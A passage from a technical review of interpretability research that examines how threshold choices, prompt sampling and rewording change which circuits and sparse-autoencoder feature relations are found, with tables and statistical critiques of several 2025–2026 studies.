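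Mahale's flip rate was 73.2% (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 73.8%), close to what it would be if there were about four equally common claims. The most common claim accounted for 41.1% of the specifications that produced a claim. The two most common claims differed in more than detail, since one placed the circuit in early layers and the other in late layers. The median Jaccard overlap between two circuits (the number of edges they share divided by the number in either) was 4%.

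All these figures exclude the 8,279 specifications (52.3% of the grid) in which no circuit met the threshold rule. This happened more often with some metrics than with others, so the remaining 7,561 specifications overrepresent the metrics that are easier to satisfy. Only about 20% of all the specifications Mahale tried produced the most common claim.

### How much of this comes from the threshold

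Comparing only specifications whose circuits came out the same size lowers the flip rate to 27%, a much larger reduction than comparing only those that share any one of the seven choices. Of the seven, sharing an evaluation metric lowers the rate most, by 13.8 percentage points to 59.4%. Sharing a threshold rule lowers it by 2.5 points, to about 71%.

Circuit size follows from the threshold rule and was not itself one of the seven choices. The rule selects the smallest circuit that reaches a given share of the full model's score. Because that score depends on the metric and the ablation, one specification may reach the required share with 10 edges while another needs 10,000. In Mahale's grid, 33% of the circuits had 10 edges and 27% had 10,000, with the rest spread over eight sizes in between.

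Circuits of different sizes will usually produce different claims, because the claims mention size. The published counts imply that 79% of all pairs had circuits of different sizes, and that about 85% of those pairs disagreed.

Differences in circuit size also explain much of the low overlap. A 10-edge circuit contained in a 10,000-edge circuit has a Jaccard overlap with it of only 0.1%. Going by the published sizes, about 47% of pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4% even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one. The median overlap of 4% is therefore weak evidence that the methods picked unrelated edges.

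The drop to 27% depends partly on the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges. At each of these sizes, all the circuits led to the same claim, so those pairs could not disagree. Without them, the flip rate among circuits of equal size is about 45%. The metric may also explain part of the drop, if circuits of the same size tend to come from the same metric. Removing size from the claim, as well as holding it fixed, left the rate at 27.1%, so the remaining disagreement is not about size.

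Keeping the top n edges, as most users of EAP do, would remove the differences in size. But the analyst would still have to choose n, and one who keeps 10 edges can give a different description from one who keeps 10,000.

### Comparison with random circuits

Mahale also ran a null baseline by putting randomly drawn sets of edges through the same program. Over the whole pool, the random circuits had a lower flip rate than the discovered ones, again because of size. A random draw of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 of the model's components, so every such draw produces the same claim, and nearly half the pool was that large. The lower flip rate therefore doesn't show that circuit discovery is less consistent than random selection.

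Among circuits of equal size, the order reverses. Discovered circuits have a flip rate of 27%, compared with 42% for random ones. The flip rates at each size were:

| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
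| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The discovered circuits agree with each other more than random circuits do at sizes up to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges the random circuits agree more, but only because their edges are spread so evenly that the program gives them all the same description. The 10-edge circuits dominate the overall comparison because they make up more than half of the equal-size pairs. For circuits that small, a flip rate of 45%, against 73% for random circuits, is reasonable evidence that the searches find something about the model, but it is still a lot of disagreement between two descriptions of the same behaviour.

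### Whether the circuits give the same answers

Circuits with different edges might still do the same job, as Bayat Makou and colleagues argue. Mahale checked, prompt by prompt, whether each circuit got the answer right. Pairs of circuits had the same result, both right or both wrong, on 60.3% of prompts. Some of that agreement is coincidence, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

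where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each circuit's errors fell independently of the other's. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than coincidence. Mahale's figure was 0.015, which puts the expected agreement at 59.7%, almost the same as the observed 60.3%.

Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, and they clearly don't succeed and fail on the same prompts. But their accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, rising with circuit size. If a correct answer means scoring the right name above the wrong one, 51% is about chance, and two circuits performing at chance will have a kappa near zero whatever edges they contain. A third of the pool had only 10 edges, so many of these circuits apparently satisfied a threshold rule without being able to do the task.

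The large circuits are better evidence, because they do the task and kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of prompts by chance, but if they worked the same way, we would expect their few errors to fall on the same prompts more often than chance. However, the errors may come from prompts where the two names score almost equally, and a small difference in the ablation could tip those either way. Kappa also compares only right and wrong answers, so it does not directly measure the computation inside the circuits.

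Mahale had also predicted that the written claims would vary more than the circuits' behaviour. Across the whole pool, they varied more by 33 percentage points, above the pre-registered minimum of 10. But the difference was below that minimum at six of the ten circuit sizes, and at five of those six, behaviour varied more than the claims. Mahale reports both the pooled results and the results by size, and warns that size may distort any similar study whose settings produce objects of different sizes.

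### How far the result extends

*Explanation Multiplicity* is a single-author study of one small model on one task. Mahale pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size with a different architecture, and specified what would count as a failure to replicate, but had not run the replication when the study appeared. A larger model has more layers and edges on which circuits can differ, but it isn't obvious whether that would raise or lower the flip rate.

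The grid also covers only the options that one software library supports. It leaves out optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. One of the library's seven documented discovery objectives failed to run on the indirect object task. The 73.2% flip rate is an average over pairs, so adding specifications that support the most common claim would lower it. Mahale's claim that it is a lower bound on the disagreement across the field's full set of reasonable choices therefore doesn't follow.

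The average also gives every combination in the grid the same weight, even those rarely used. Some of the flips are correct, because different ablations can be used to answer different questions. That defence is weaker if the documentation states the claim without the question it answers. Mahale proposes that anyone filing such a claim also report how much of the grid supports it.

Results from other models are similar, though no study repeats the full grid. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks, then built the task's circuit from those kept for at least half the prompts. They used both EAP-IG and relevance patching, a similar method that replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The two methods' circuits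 for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. At these settings, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Differences in circuit size are unlikely to be the main reason, because both methods started from the same 10%, although the half-the-prompts rule could have left the final circuits with different sizes.

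The share of prompts for which a component must appear is itself a threshold. With EAP-IG, the shared circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components in each prompt's own circuit. When Li and Subramani required a component to appear for every prompt, average coverage was 38.5%. For individual neurons, coverage was only 3.9% when a neuron had to appear for half the prompts, and nearly zero when it had to appear for 85%. A researcher using the 85% setting would conclude that most of these tasks have no shared neuron circuit.

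*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) isolates the effect of the threshold more cleanly, because nothing else changes. It uses attribution graphs, which estimate how learned features, similar to SAE latents, affect one another on a single prompt. When each graph is pruned, one threshold sets how much of the total influence the remaining nodes must account for, and another does the same for edges. Raising the node threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 and the edge threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increased the circuit from 625 edges to about 25,000. Across nine combinations of the two thresholds, the average overlap between circuits from the same graph was 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.35 in Llama 3.2 1B.

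Parekh chose those nine combinations so that some would keep few nodes and many edges, and others many nodes and few edges. This probably makes the overlap lower than it would be for two settings picked by habit. The strongest edges were much less sensitive to the settings. In a larger grid of 25 combinations, edges that survived all of them had, on average, about 70 times the influence of edges that survived only one.

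## How new data moves edges across the threshold

A new set of prompts can change the circuit even when the model and every setting stay the same. Discovery methods score edges on a sample of prompts, and a second sample from the same task gives each edge a slightly different score. This difference can add or remove edges that score near the threshold, but not those far above or below it.

### Edges near the threshold

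Researchers want to know an edge's average effect over every prompt that counts as an example of the task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write this target as

μ_e = E[S(e, x, x′)],

where S(e, x, x′) is the change in output when edge e takes its value from the altered prompt x′ during a run on the normal prompt x, and E is the average over all such pairs. Nobody can run every pair, so pipelines compare the threshold with an average over n of them. If the effect has a standard deviation of s from prompt to prompt, an average over n independent prompts typically misses μ_e by about s/√n.

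Suppose the threshold is 0.0100 and s is 0.0050. The typical error is then 0.0005 with 100 prompts and 0.00025 with 400. If the errors follow a bell curve, an edge enters the circuit this often:

| True score of the edge | 100 prompts | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0090 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.0095 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.0100 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.0105 | 84% | 98% |
| 0.0110 | 98% | 100% |

Using four times as many prompts halves the range of scores for which it is uncertain whether an edge will pass the threshold. An edge whose true score is exactly at the threshold has an even chance of passing, regardless of the number of prompts.

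Edges that score close to the threshold lower the overlap between circuits found on different samples of prompts. Suppose 80 edges score far above the threshold and 40 score right at it, each with an even chance of being included. Each sample then returns about 100 edges, the 80 plus roughly half of the 40. Two samples will share about 90 edges out of the 110 that appear in either, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.82. For the overlap to fall to 0.56, more than half of each circuit's edges would have to be ones that score right at the threshold.

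The selection step amplifies noise because a small change in an edge's score can add the edge to the circuit or remove it. Méloux and colleagues argue that any method that averages scores over a sample and then selects edges will have this problem, however it computes the scores. Many pipelines also delete edges that lead nowhere, which can make the problem worse. If a head's only outgoing edge falls below the threshold, the edges into that head are deleted too, even if their scores haven't changed. Keeping the top n edges doesn't avoid the problem, since the score of the nth edge also changes with the sample.

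### How much scores and circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues measured the variation between prompts by ablating the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time on individual prompts for the indirect object and year-comparison tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average effect. The estimates from EAP were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the average.

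A single prompt gives a noisy estimate of an edge's effect, but averaging over many prompts removes much of the noise. If the standard deviation across prompts equals the average effect, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the typical error to a tenth of the effect. The edges most likely to cross the threshold on new data are therefore those that score within 10% or 20% of it, and how much the circuit changes depends on how many edges are in that range.

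They then measured the effect on whole circuits, using EAP-IG on three tasks. The third task was subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. They drew 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, and also tried new datasets from the same source and paraphrased prompts. The average overlaps between circuits were:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
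|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing years, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Comparing years, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
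| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The published average overlaps are 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The perfect overlap in the last row is trivial, because that circuit has only one edge. Across the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

The bootstrap gives the lowest overlap, which is odd because a bootstrap resample should disturb an average about as much as a new sample of the same size. The experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts or the size of the circuits. The circuits did differ in quality. For the indirect object task in Llama 3.2 1B, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling noise,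 but this comparison is weak evidence for that.

Overlap can also be low when very few edges changed, if the circuit is small. In a separate comparison of methods, EAP-IG's usual settings gave circuits of seven edges for the indirect object task in both Llama models. Replacing two of the seven leaves five shared edges out of nine distinct ones, an overlap of 0.56.

In another experiment, they varied the resampling and several settings together for the year-comparison task in GPT-2 small, producing 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the changes were confined to a small set of edges. Of those, seven were in more than 80% of the circuits, and about half were in fewer than 10%.

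### A less noisy score

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when new prompts are drawn from the same source. Rephrasing variance is the change when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is the spread of a circuit's faithfulness across individual prompts. They consider this last kind largely harmless because the extreme values mostly come from dividing by numbers near zero, as in Miller and colleagues' scores.

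They propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP) to reduce resampling variance. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope along the path between the two prompts by the total change in the edge's activation. This gives each step along the path equal weight, even if the activation moved a long way in one step and hardly at all in another. CEAP multiplies each slope by the movement in that step:

Σ (∂M/∂a)_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k),

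where M is the output measure, a_k is the activation at step k, and the sum runs over all the steps.

In an example from their proof, edge A's activation moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, with slopes of 1, 0 and 1, so its real effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 1.11. Edge B's activation moves by 1 in every step with a slope of 1/3, so its real effect is 1, and both EAP-IG and CEAP score it correctly. With a threshold of 1.05, EAP-IG would keep A and delete B, although B has the larger effect. CEAP gives A its true score of 0.67 and ranks B above A.

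Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always gets this ranking right when the output is a sum of separate branches, and that EAP-IG sometimes doesn't. The proof doesn't cover interactions between branches, which real networks also have. The proof is also about the order of the edges rather than their variance, so only experiments support the claim that CEAP is more stable.

For each of three tasks, those experiments used four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They covered four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. Across samples, CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. The results are curves for each template and circuit size, with no overall average. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's. In GPT-2 XL, they reached good faithfulness with fewer edges on nearly all the agreement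 templates, but the results for the other two tasks were inconclusive.

### Edges whose sign changes

Noise can also push a score across zero, so that an edge that seemed to help the right answer now seems to hurt it. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the same data. In GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative score in others. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%. Both figures leave out edges whose average score was practically zero.

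They tried removing inconsistent edges before building the circuit. For each edge, they took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its scores over ten bootstrap resamples and calculated the interval

μ ± 1.96 · σ/√10.

They kept the edge only if the whole interval lay beyond a significance threshold, on the positive or the negative side.

This filter is weaker than its nominal 95% confidence level suggests. Each bootstrap score is already an average over a full-sized dataset, so σ estimates the error in the score, and dividing it by √10 makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be. If an edge's μ and σ are both 0.002, the formula gives an interval from 0.0008 to 0.0032. Without the division, the interval runs from about −0.002 to 0.006, which includes zero, so the edge's sign is uncertain.

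Nikankin and colleagues measured the effect of the filter with the MIB benchmark's CPR, where higher is better, and CMD, where lower is better. On the validation data, the filter had these effects:

| Task and model | CPR before | CPR after | CMD before | CMD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
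| Indirect object, Gemma 2 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma 2 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Science questions, Gemma 2 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

CPR improved in all six cases, but CMD got worse in four. Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so the increase from 2.93 to 3.19 in GPT-2 small came from circuits that did the task better than the model they were meant to explain. The filter may have hurt CMD because the larger circuits need some of the removed edges to reproduce the model's full behaviour.

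Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with an optimiser that chooses all the edges jointly. On the test data, CPR improved in four of the six cases and fell in two. Filtering for consistent edges can therefore help a researcher who wants a circuit that performs well, but it is riskier for one who wants to describe the model.

### Rephrased prompts

More data reduces sampling noise, but it won't lead to one circuit if the model handles different wordings in different ways. Wu and colleagues argue that models do this. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, written in various templates, and compared the circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also differed between templates on the indirect object and year-comparison tasks, in both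 GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

They also took two prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", and tested each prompt's circuit on the other. The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges, with an overlap of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model favoured the right verb form by 0.12 in probability, but the first prompt's circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.22. The second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt, favouring the right form by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

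These two prompts are only one pair, and they differ in more than wording. The verb has to agree with the first noun, "senators", in the first prompt and with the nearer noun, "parent", in the second, so a model could plausibly use different edges for each. The indirect object templates are better evidence about wording because the rule for finding the answer is the same in all of them.

Méloux and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, which seems to conflict with these results. But they compared circuits from whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts, and averaging over a dataset can hide differences between templates. Méloux and colleagues also didn't paraphrase the agreement task, where the split in GPT-2 small was sharp.

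Averaging also makes the circuit depend on the mix of templates. If an edge scores 0.016 on one template and 0 on another, its average over equal numbers of each is 0.008, which is below a threshold of 0.010. If 70% of the prompts use the first template, the average is 0.0112 and the edge enters the circuit. Adding more prompts in the same proportions will only make each result more certain.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible. The experiments don't show this, because many templates could still share a few circuits, as the two groups in GPT-2 small suggest. Training a model to have few nonzero weights didn't make circuits from different templates more alike. On a task about closing quotation marks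 in code, their overlap averaged 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a sparse one with similar test loss.

*Beyond Patching* treats differences between paraphrases as noise to remove. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, averages the gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt and then searches for directions that the averaged gradients share. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the attention heads in its top-ten lists all belonged to the known circuit. This shows that the method finds heads that matter across wordings, but it can't show that the model uses the same edges for each wording, because averaging removes the differences between paraphrases.

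### Different edges with the same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the template fixed and changed only the words. In their copying task, a model has to predict D after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They filled the sequences with words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a control condition with a natural mix. They ran ACDC on three separate samples from each of the five conditions, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. They chose τ for each model on the control condition and used it for every band, so differences between bands can't come from tuning the threshold.

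The circuits showed some signs of specialising by word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but only by 0.01 to 0.03. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.39 within a band and 0.37 between bands. New samples of the same kind of prompt therefore accounted for nearly all the mismatch between circuits.

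Between 87% and 93% of the edges found in only one condition appeared in just one of that condition's three samples. In an EAP-IG ranking, 59% to 84% of these condition-specific edges fell below the cutoff for a circuit of the same size, while edges common to all five conditions ranked well above it. The edges that seemed specialised were mostly near the selection boundary, where small changes in the data decide whether an edge is selected.

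To test what these edges do, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. Accuracy on that band rose by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy on the other conditions rose 81% to 97% as much, so the added edges were useful but not specialised. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy without any condition-specific edges. Many of the edges can evidently replace one another, like the two components in the A-or-B network. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation, meaning that the circuits differ in a way that looks meaningful but show no matching difference in function when tested.

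Whole circuits were less interchangeable than these figures suggest. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. A second set of 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement supports that explanation, since those circuits were not consistently larger for rarer words and the imbalance was reversed in four of the five models. Condition-specific edges again transferred well, at 94% to 99%.

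The researchers also swapped activations at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the activation probably already contains the answer. The result is therefore better evidence that the models store answers in the same form across bands than that they compute them in the same way.

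A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the team ran a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where one cue signalled copying from the prompt and the other signalled using a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and ablation showed that six of these relied on attention heads for copying and MLP blocks for the table. In those six, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two clearly separate mechanisms, but they might miss a partial difference inside a large model, where the same heads could function slightly differently.

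The evaluation method also had a large effect on accuracy. For the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher with source-level evaluation, which keeps all of a component's outgoing edges, than with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected ones. The largest gap was in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, where accuracy was about 12% with edge-level evaluation and 97% with source-level. Most of that 97% depended on edges that weren't in the set, so source-level evaluation can make two different sets of edges look equally good when neither is sufficient.

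### Whether different circuits are one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that discovery algorithms pick from many circuits that do the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* reaches the opposite conclusion for GPT-2 small, where the prompts one circuit got right barely predicted which prompts another got right (κ = 0.015). Mahale presents this as an answer to the phantom-specialisation argument, but the two studies varied different things.

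The copying study changed the words and the sample of prompts but used the same ablation, metric and threshold for all of a model's circuits. Mahale also changed the ablation, metric, threshold rule and search method. In Mahale's study, the random seed selects the prompts. Comparing only circuits with the same seed lowered the flip rate by 0.09 percentage points, while comparing only circuits with the same metric lowered it by 13.8. Very little of the disagreement in GPT-2 small therefore came from the kind of change the copying study tested.

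The circuits also differed in quality. For models above 70 million parameters, every copying circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band, while the weakest of Mahale's circuits performed at about chance. The choice of ablation and altered prompts together explained 79% of the variation in the logarithm of the size of Mahale's circuits. A circuit that can't do the task won't agree with one that can, even if its few edges belong to the same mechanism.

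Poor circuits can't fully explain the low κ, since κ was also near zero for Mahale's largest circuits. But the copying circuits might not have had a much higher κ. In the four larger models, pairs of copying circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts, and their average accuracies were between 88% and 96%. If their errors were unrelated, two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of prompts, and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%. The reported agreement is therefore about what would be expected by chance.

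This weakens one argument for a single mechanism but not the stronger ones, which are the shared edges and the transfer of condition-specific edges between bands. Errors on close decisions also affect the transfer tests much less than they affect kappa.

For new samples of the same kind of prompt, the evidence favours one mechanism with interchangeable edges, at least for copying and verb agreement in Pythia models. This evidence doesn't cover new templates, where Wu and colleagues found a circuit that reversed the model's preference on another prompt. It also doesn't cover circuits that differ in ablation, metric and size.

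## How thresholds declare dependencies and opposites between features

A circuit search starts from a graph of connections given by the model's architecture, but there is no such graph for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. To find latents that depend on or oppose one another, researchers score pairs by how often both are active or by the angle between their directions, and declare a relation when the score crosses a threshold. These scores are computed without ablation, so they describe the data and the dictionary, and any claim about how the model computes is an inference from them.

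### Four scores for a pair of latents

P(i) is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, and P(i, j) is the share on which latents i and j are both active. Some pipelines count image patches, sentences or whole documents instead of tokens.

The conditional probability P(i | j) = P(i, j) / P(j) is the share of j's active tokens on which i is also active. It can differ from P(j | i), since a latent for turtles may be active wherever a latent for leatherback turtles is, but not the other way round. Researchers take a high P(i | j) to mean that j is a special case or a part of i.

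Jaccard overlap, which earlier sections used to compare circuits, here compares the sets of tokens on which two latents are active. It is symmetric, and researchers usually take a high value to mean that the two latents belong to the same topic.

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) compares P(i, j) with the value it would have if the latents were independent:

NPMI = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / −log P(i, j).

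It is 0 for independent latents, 1 for latents that always appear together, and −1 for latents that never appear together. A high value is supposed to indicate an association that the latents' own frequencies don't explain.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two latents, regardless of their activity. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. Researchers take a strongly negative value to mean that the two latents represent opposites.

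The three scores based on activity can disagree about the same pair:

| Pair of latents | Conditional probability | Jaccard overlap | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, active on 80% and 1% of tokens | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Active on 1%, always within another's 2% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Active on 0.1%, always within another's 20% | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.23 |

(The conditional probability is that of the more common latent, given the rarer one.)

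All three pairs, including the independent one, pass a conditional-probability threshold of 0.75. Switching to an NPMI threshold of 0.6 fixes that error by excluding the independent pair, but it introduces another by also excluding the last pair, in which the rarer latent could well be a special case of the more common one.

### Parents at a threshold of 0.75

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) used conditional probability to arrange the concepts of a vision model into a hierarchy in *CFM*. They trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. For each pair of latents, they computed the probability that the first is active on an image patch given that the second is, weighting each patch by the second latent's activation. If the probability was at least 0.75, they drew an edge from the first latent, the parent, to the second, the child.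 In the resulting graph, "sailboat" is a child of "ship boat".

The edges also affect the latents' names. The method names a latent by finding the word closest to its direction, after adding the directions of its parents. One latent for baked potatoes had a direction that, on its own, was closest to "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. Adding the parent "potatoes" gave a sensible name. Adding a spurious parent could similarly result in a wrong name.

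Wittenmayer and colleagues chose the 0.75 threshold by inspecting the hierarchies and taking the lowest value that avoided spurious children. They say it transfers well to other SAEs and datasets. Their ablation studies vary the dictionary size, the number of active latents and the SAE type, but not the threshold, so readers can't tell how many edges would appear or disappear at 0.70 or 0.80.

A very common latent can become the parent of latents it is unrelated to. Suppose latent A is active on 80% of tokens and latent B is independent of it. A is then also active on 80% of the tokens where B is active, so P(A | B) is 0.80 and A becomes B's parent. If all the other latents in a dictionary of 24,576 were independent of A, A would have 24,575 children.

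A larger sample makes the spurious edge more certain. If B is active on only 100 of the sampled tokens, sampling error keeps the estimate below 0.75 about 9% of the time, but this almost never happens if B is active on 1,000. A can even become the parent of a latent with which it is negatively correlated. If A is active on 76% of C's tokens, it is less common there than elsewhere, but the pair still passes the 0.75 threshold.

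A latent this common would be an extreme outlier in *CFM*. Only 12 latents are active on an average patch, so the average latent is active on about 0.15% of patches. Counting patches instead of whole images also prevents some spurious edges, such as one between "cow" and "field", which often appear in the same picture but in different patches. However, the training objective pushes the first 65 or so latents to carry coarse, general content, and these are the most likely to be common. Comparing P(A | B) with P(A) would identify any edge that comes from frequency alone.

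Wittenmayer and colleagues had human raters score 990 of the edges for how closely the two concepts were related. The raters gave most pairs one of the top two scores out of five. They also scored 110 random pairs, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored one of these above 3. This removes careless raters, but it also guarantees that the remaining scores for random pairs are low, so those scores can't serve as a null baseline.

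They also had a language model, GPT-5.5, judge 1,000 declared edges. It found both concepts coherent in 727 pairs and a clear parent-child relation in 376 of those. The direction matched the graph's in 300 of the 376, or 80%, where guessing would match about half. This is good evidence that the method gets the direction right when there is one. But the judge confirmed only 30% of the 1,000 edges, and it found no clear parent or child in nearly half of the coherent pairs. Some of these may be real relations that five example images per concept were too few to show. Testing the judge on random pairs would show how often it reports a parent where none exists.

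### Absorbed latents at a threshold of 0.1

A much lower threshold appears in work on models of extreme weather. Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues (2026), in *SAE-Xplainers*, looked for feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general latent should cover, so the general one stays inactive there. They described each latent with if-then rules about variables such as humidity and latitude, and grouped latents whose rules were nearly the same. For each latent i in a group they then calculated

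ρ_i = Σ |I_i ∩ I_l| / |I_i|,

where I_i is the set of patches on which latent i is active and the sum runs over the other latents l in the group. They called a latent absorbed if ρ_i was at least 0.1.

A pair of independent latents would rarely reach a ρ of 0.1. The SAE has 4,096 latents, four of which are active on each patch, so an average unrelated partner would add only about 0.001. But ρ is a sum over partners, so it grows with the size of the group. Ten partners that are each active on 1% of a latent's patches are enough to reach 0.1.

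A bigger problem is that ρ measures co-occurrence, which can be high without any absorption. If a general latent is active on every patch where a specific one is, nothing has been absorbed, yet the specific latent has a ρ of at least 1. The grouping also makes co-occurrence likely. In one published example, the rules for two latents both pick out warm sea between 120 and 140 degrees east and south of 10 degrees south. One shares 4,763 of its 11,982 active patches with the other, a ratio of 0.40. Two latents that respond to the same stretch of ocean would often be active together whether or not one had absorbed part of the other.

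Porta and colleagues give no reason for their threshold of 0.1. They report how their results change across six levels of rule complexity, but not across other thresholds, and they don't compare their groups with random ones. Within the co-occurring groups, they also calculate an absorption score from an existing benchmark, which was 0.22 for the pair in the example. That score tests for absorption more directly, so it is better evidence than the co-occurrence rule.

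### Knowledge graphs from co-occurrence

In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built a graph of the concepts in a biology textbook from an SAE with about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. They first filtered out latents that weren't specific to biology, using a history textbook and a geology textbook for contrast. They counted a latent as present in a sentence if its highest activation there exceeded that latent's own threshold, and in a paragraph or chapter if it was present in any sentence there. They then scored pairs of latents by Jaccard overlap, and an automated step labeled the edges with readable descriptions of the relation.

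Jaccard overlap depends heavily on the size of the unit of text. Suppose two independent latents each appear in 5% of sentences. Their overlap across sentences is 0.03. In paragraphs of ten sentences, each latent appears about 40% of the time and the overlap is 0.25. In chapters of several hundred sentences, both are almost always present and the overlap is close to 1. A fixed threshold that excludes nearly every unrelated pair of latents at the sentence level could include nearly every pair at the chapter level.

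Winnicki and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by keeping each latent's strongest neighbours. Like keeping the top n edges of a circuit, this returns neighbours even for a latent with no real relations. In the labelling step, they then look for a phrase to describe each edge, and a fluent phrase can make a weak edge look like an established fact.

Winnicki and colleagues' main check is whether the graph reflects the book's structure. Latents from the same chapter lie close together, and subchapters on the respiratory system occupy overlapping but distinguishable areas. The graph's layout doesn't use the chapter labels, but they acknowledge that the filter considers how strongly a latent is concentrated in particular chapters. Selecting latents that belong to one chapter makes the graph more likely to divide by chapter.

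The main results include no randomised graph. Shuffling each latent's appearances among the sentences of the same chapter would produce one that keeps the chapters' topics but breaks any link between latents beyond appearing in the same chapters. If this graph separated the chapters equally well, the match with the textbook would be evidence that the latents track topics, but not that individual edges are meaningful.

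### Searching for surprising pairs with NPMI

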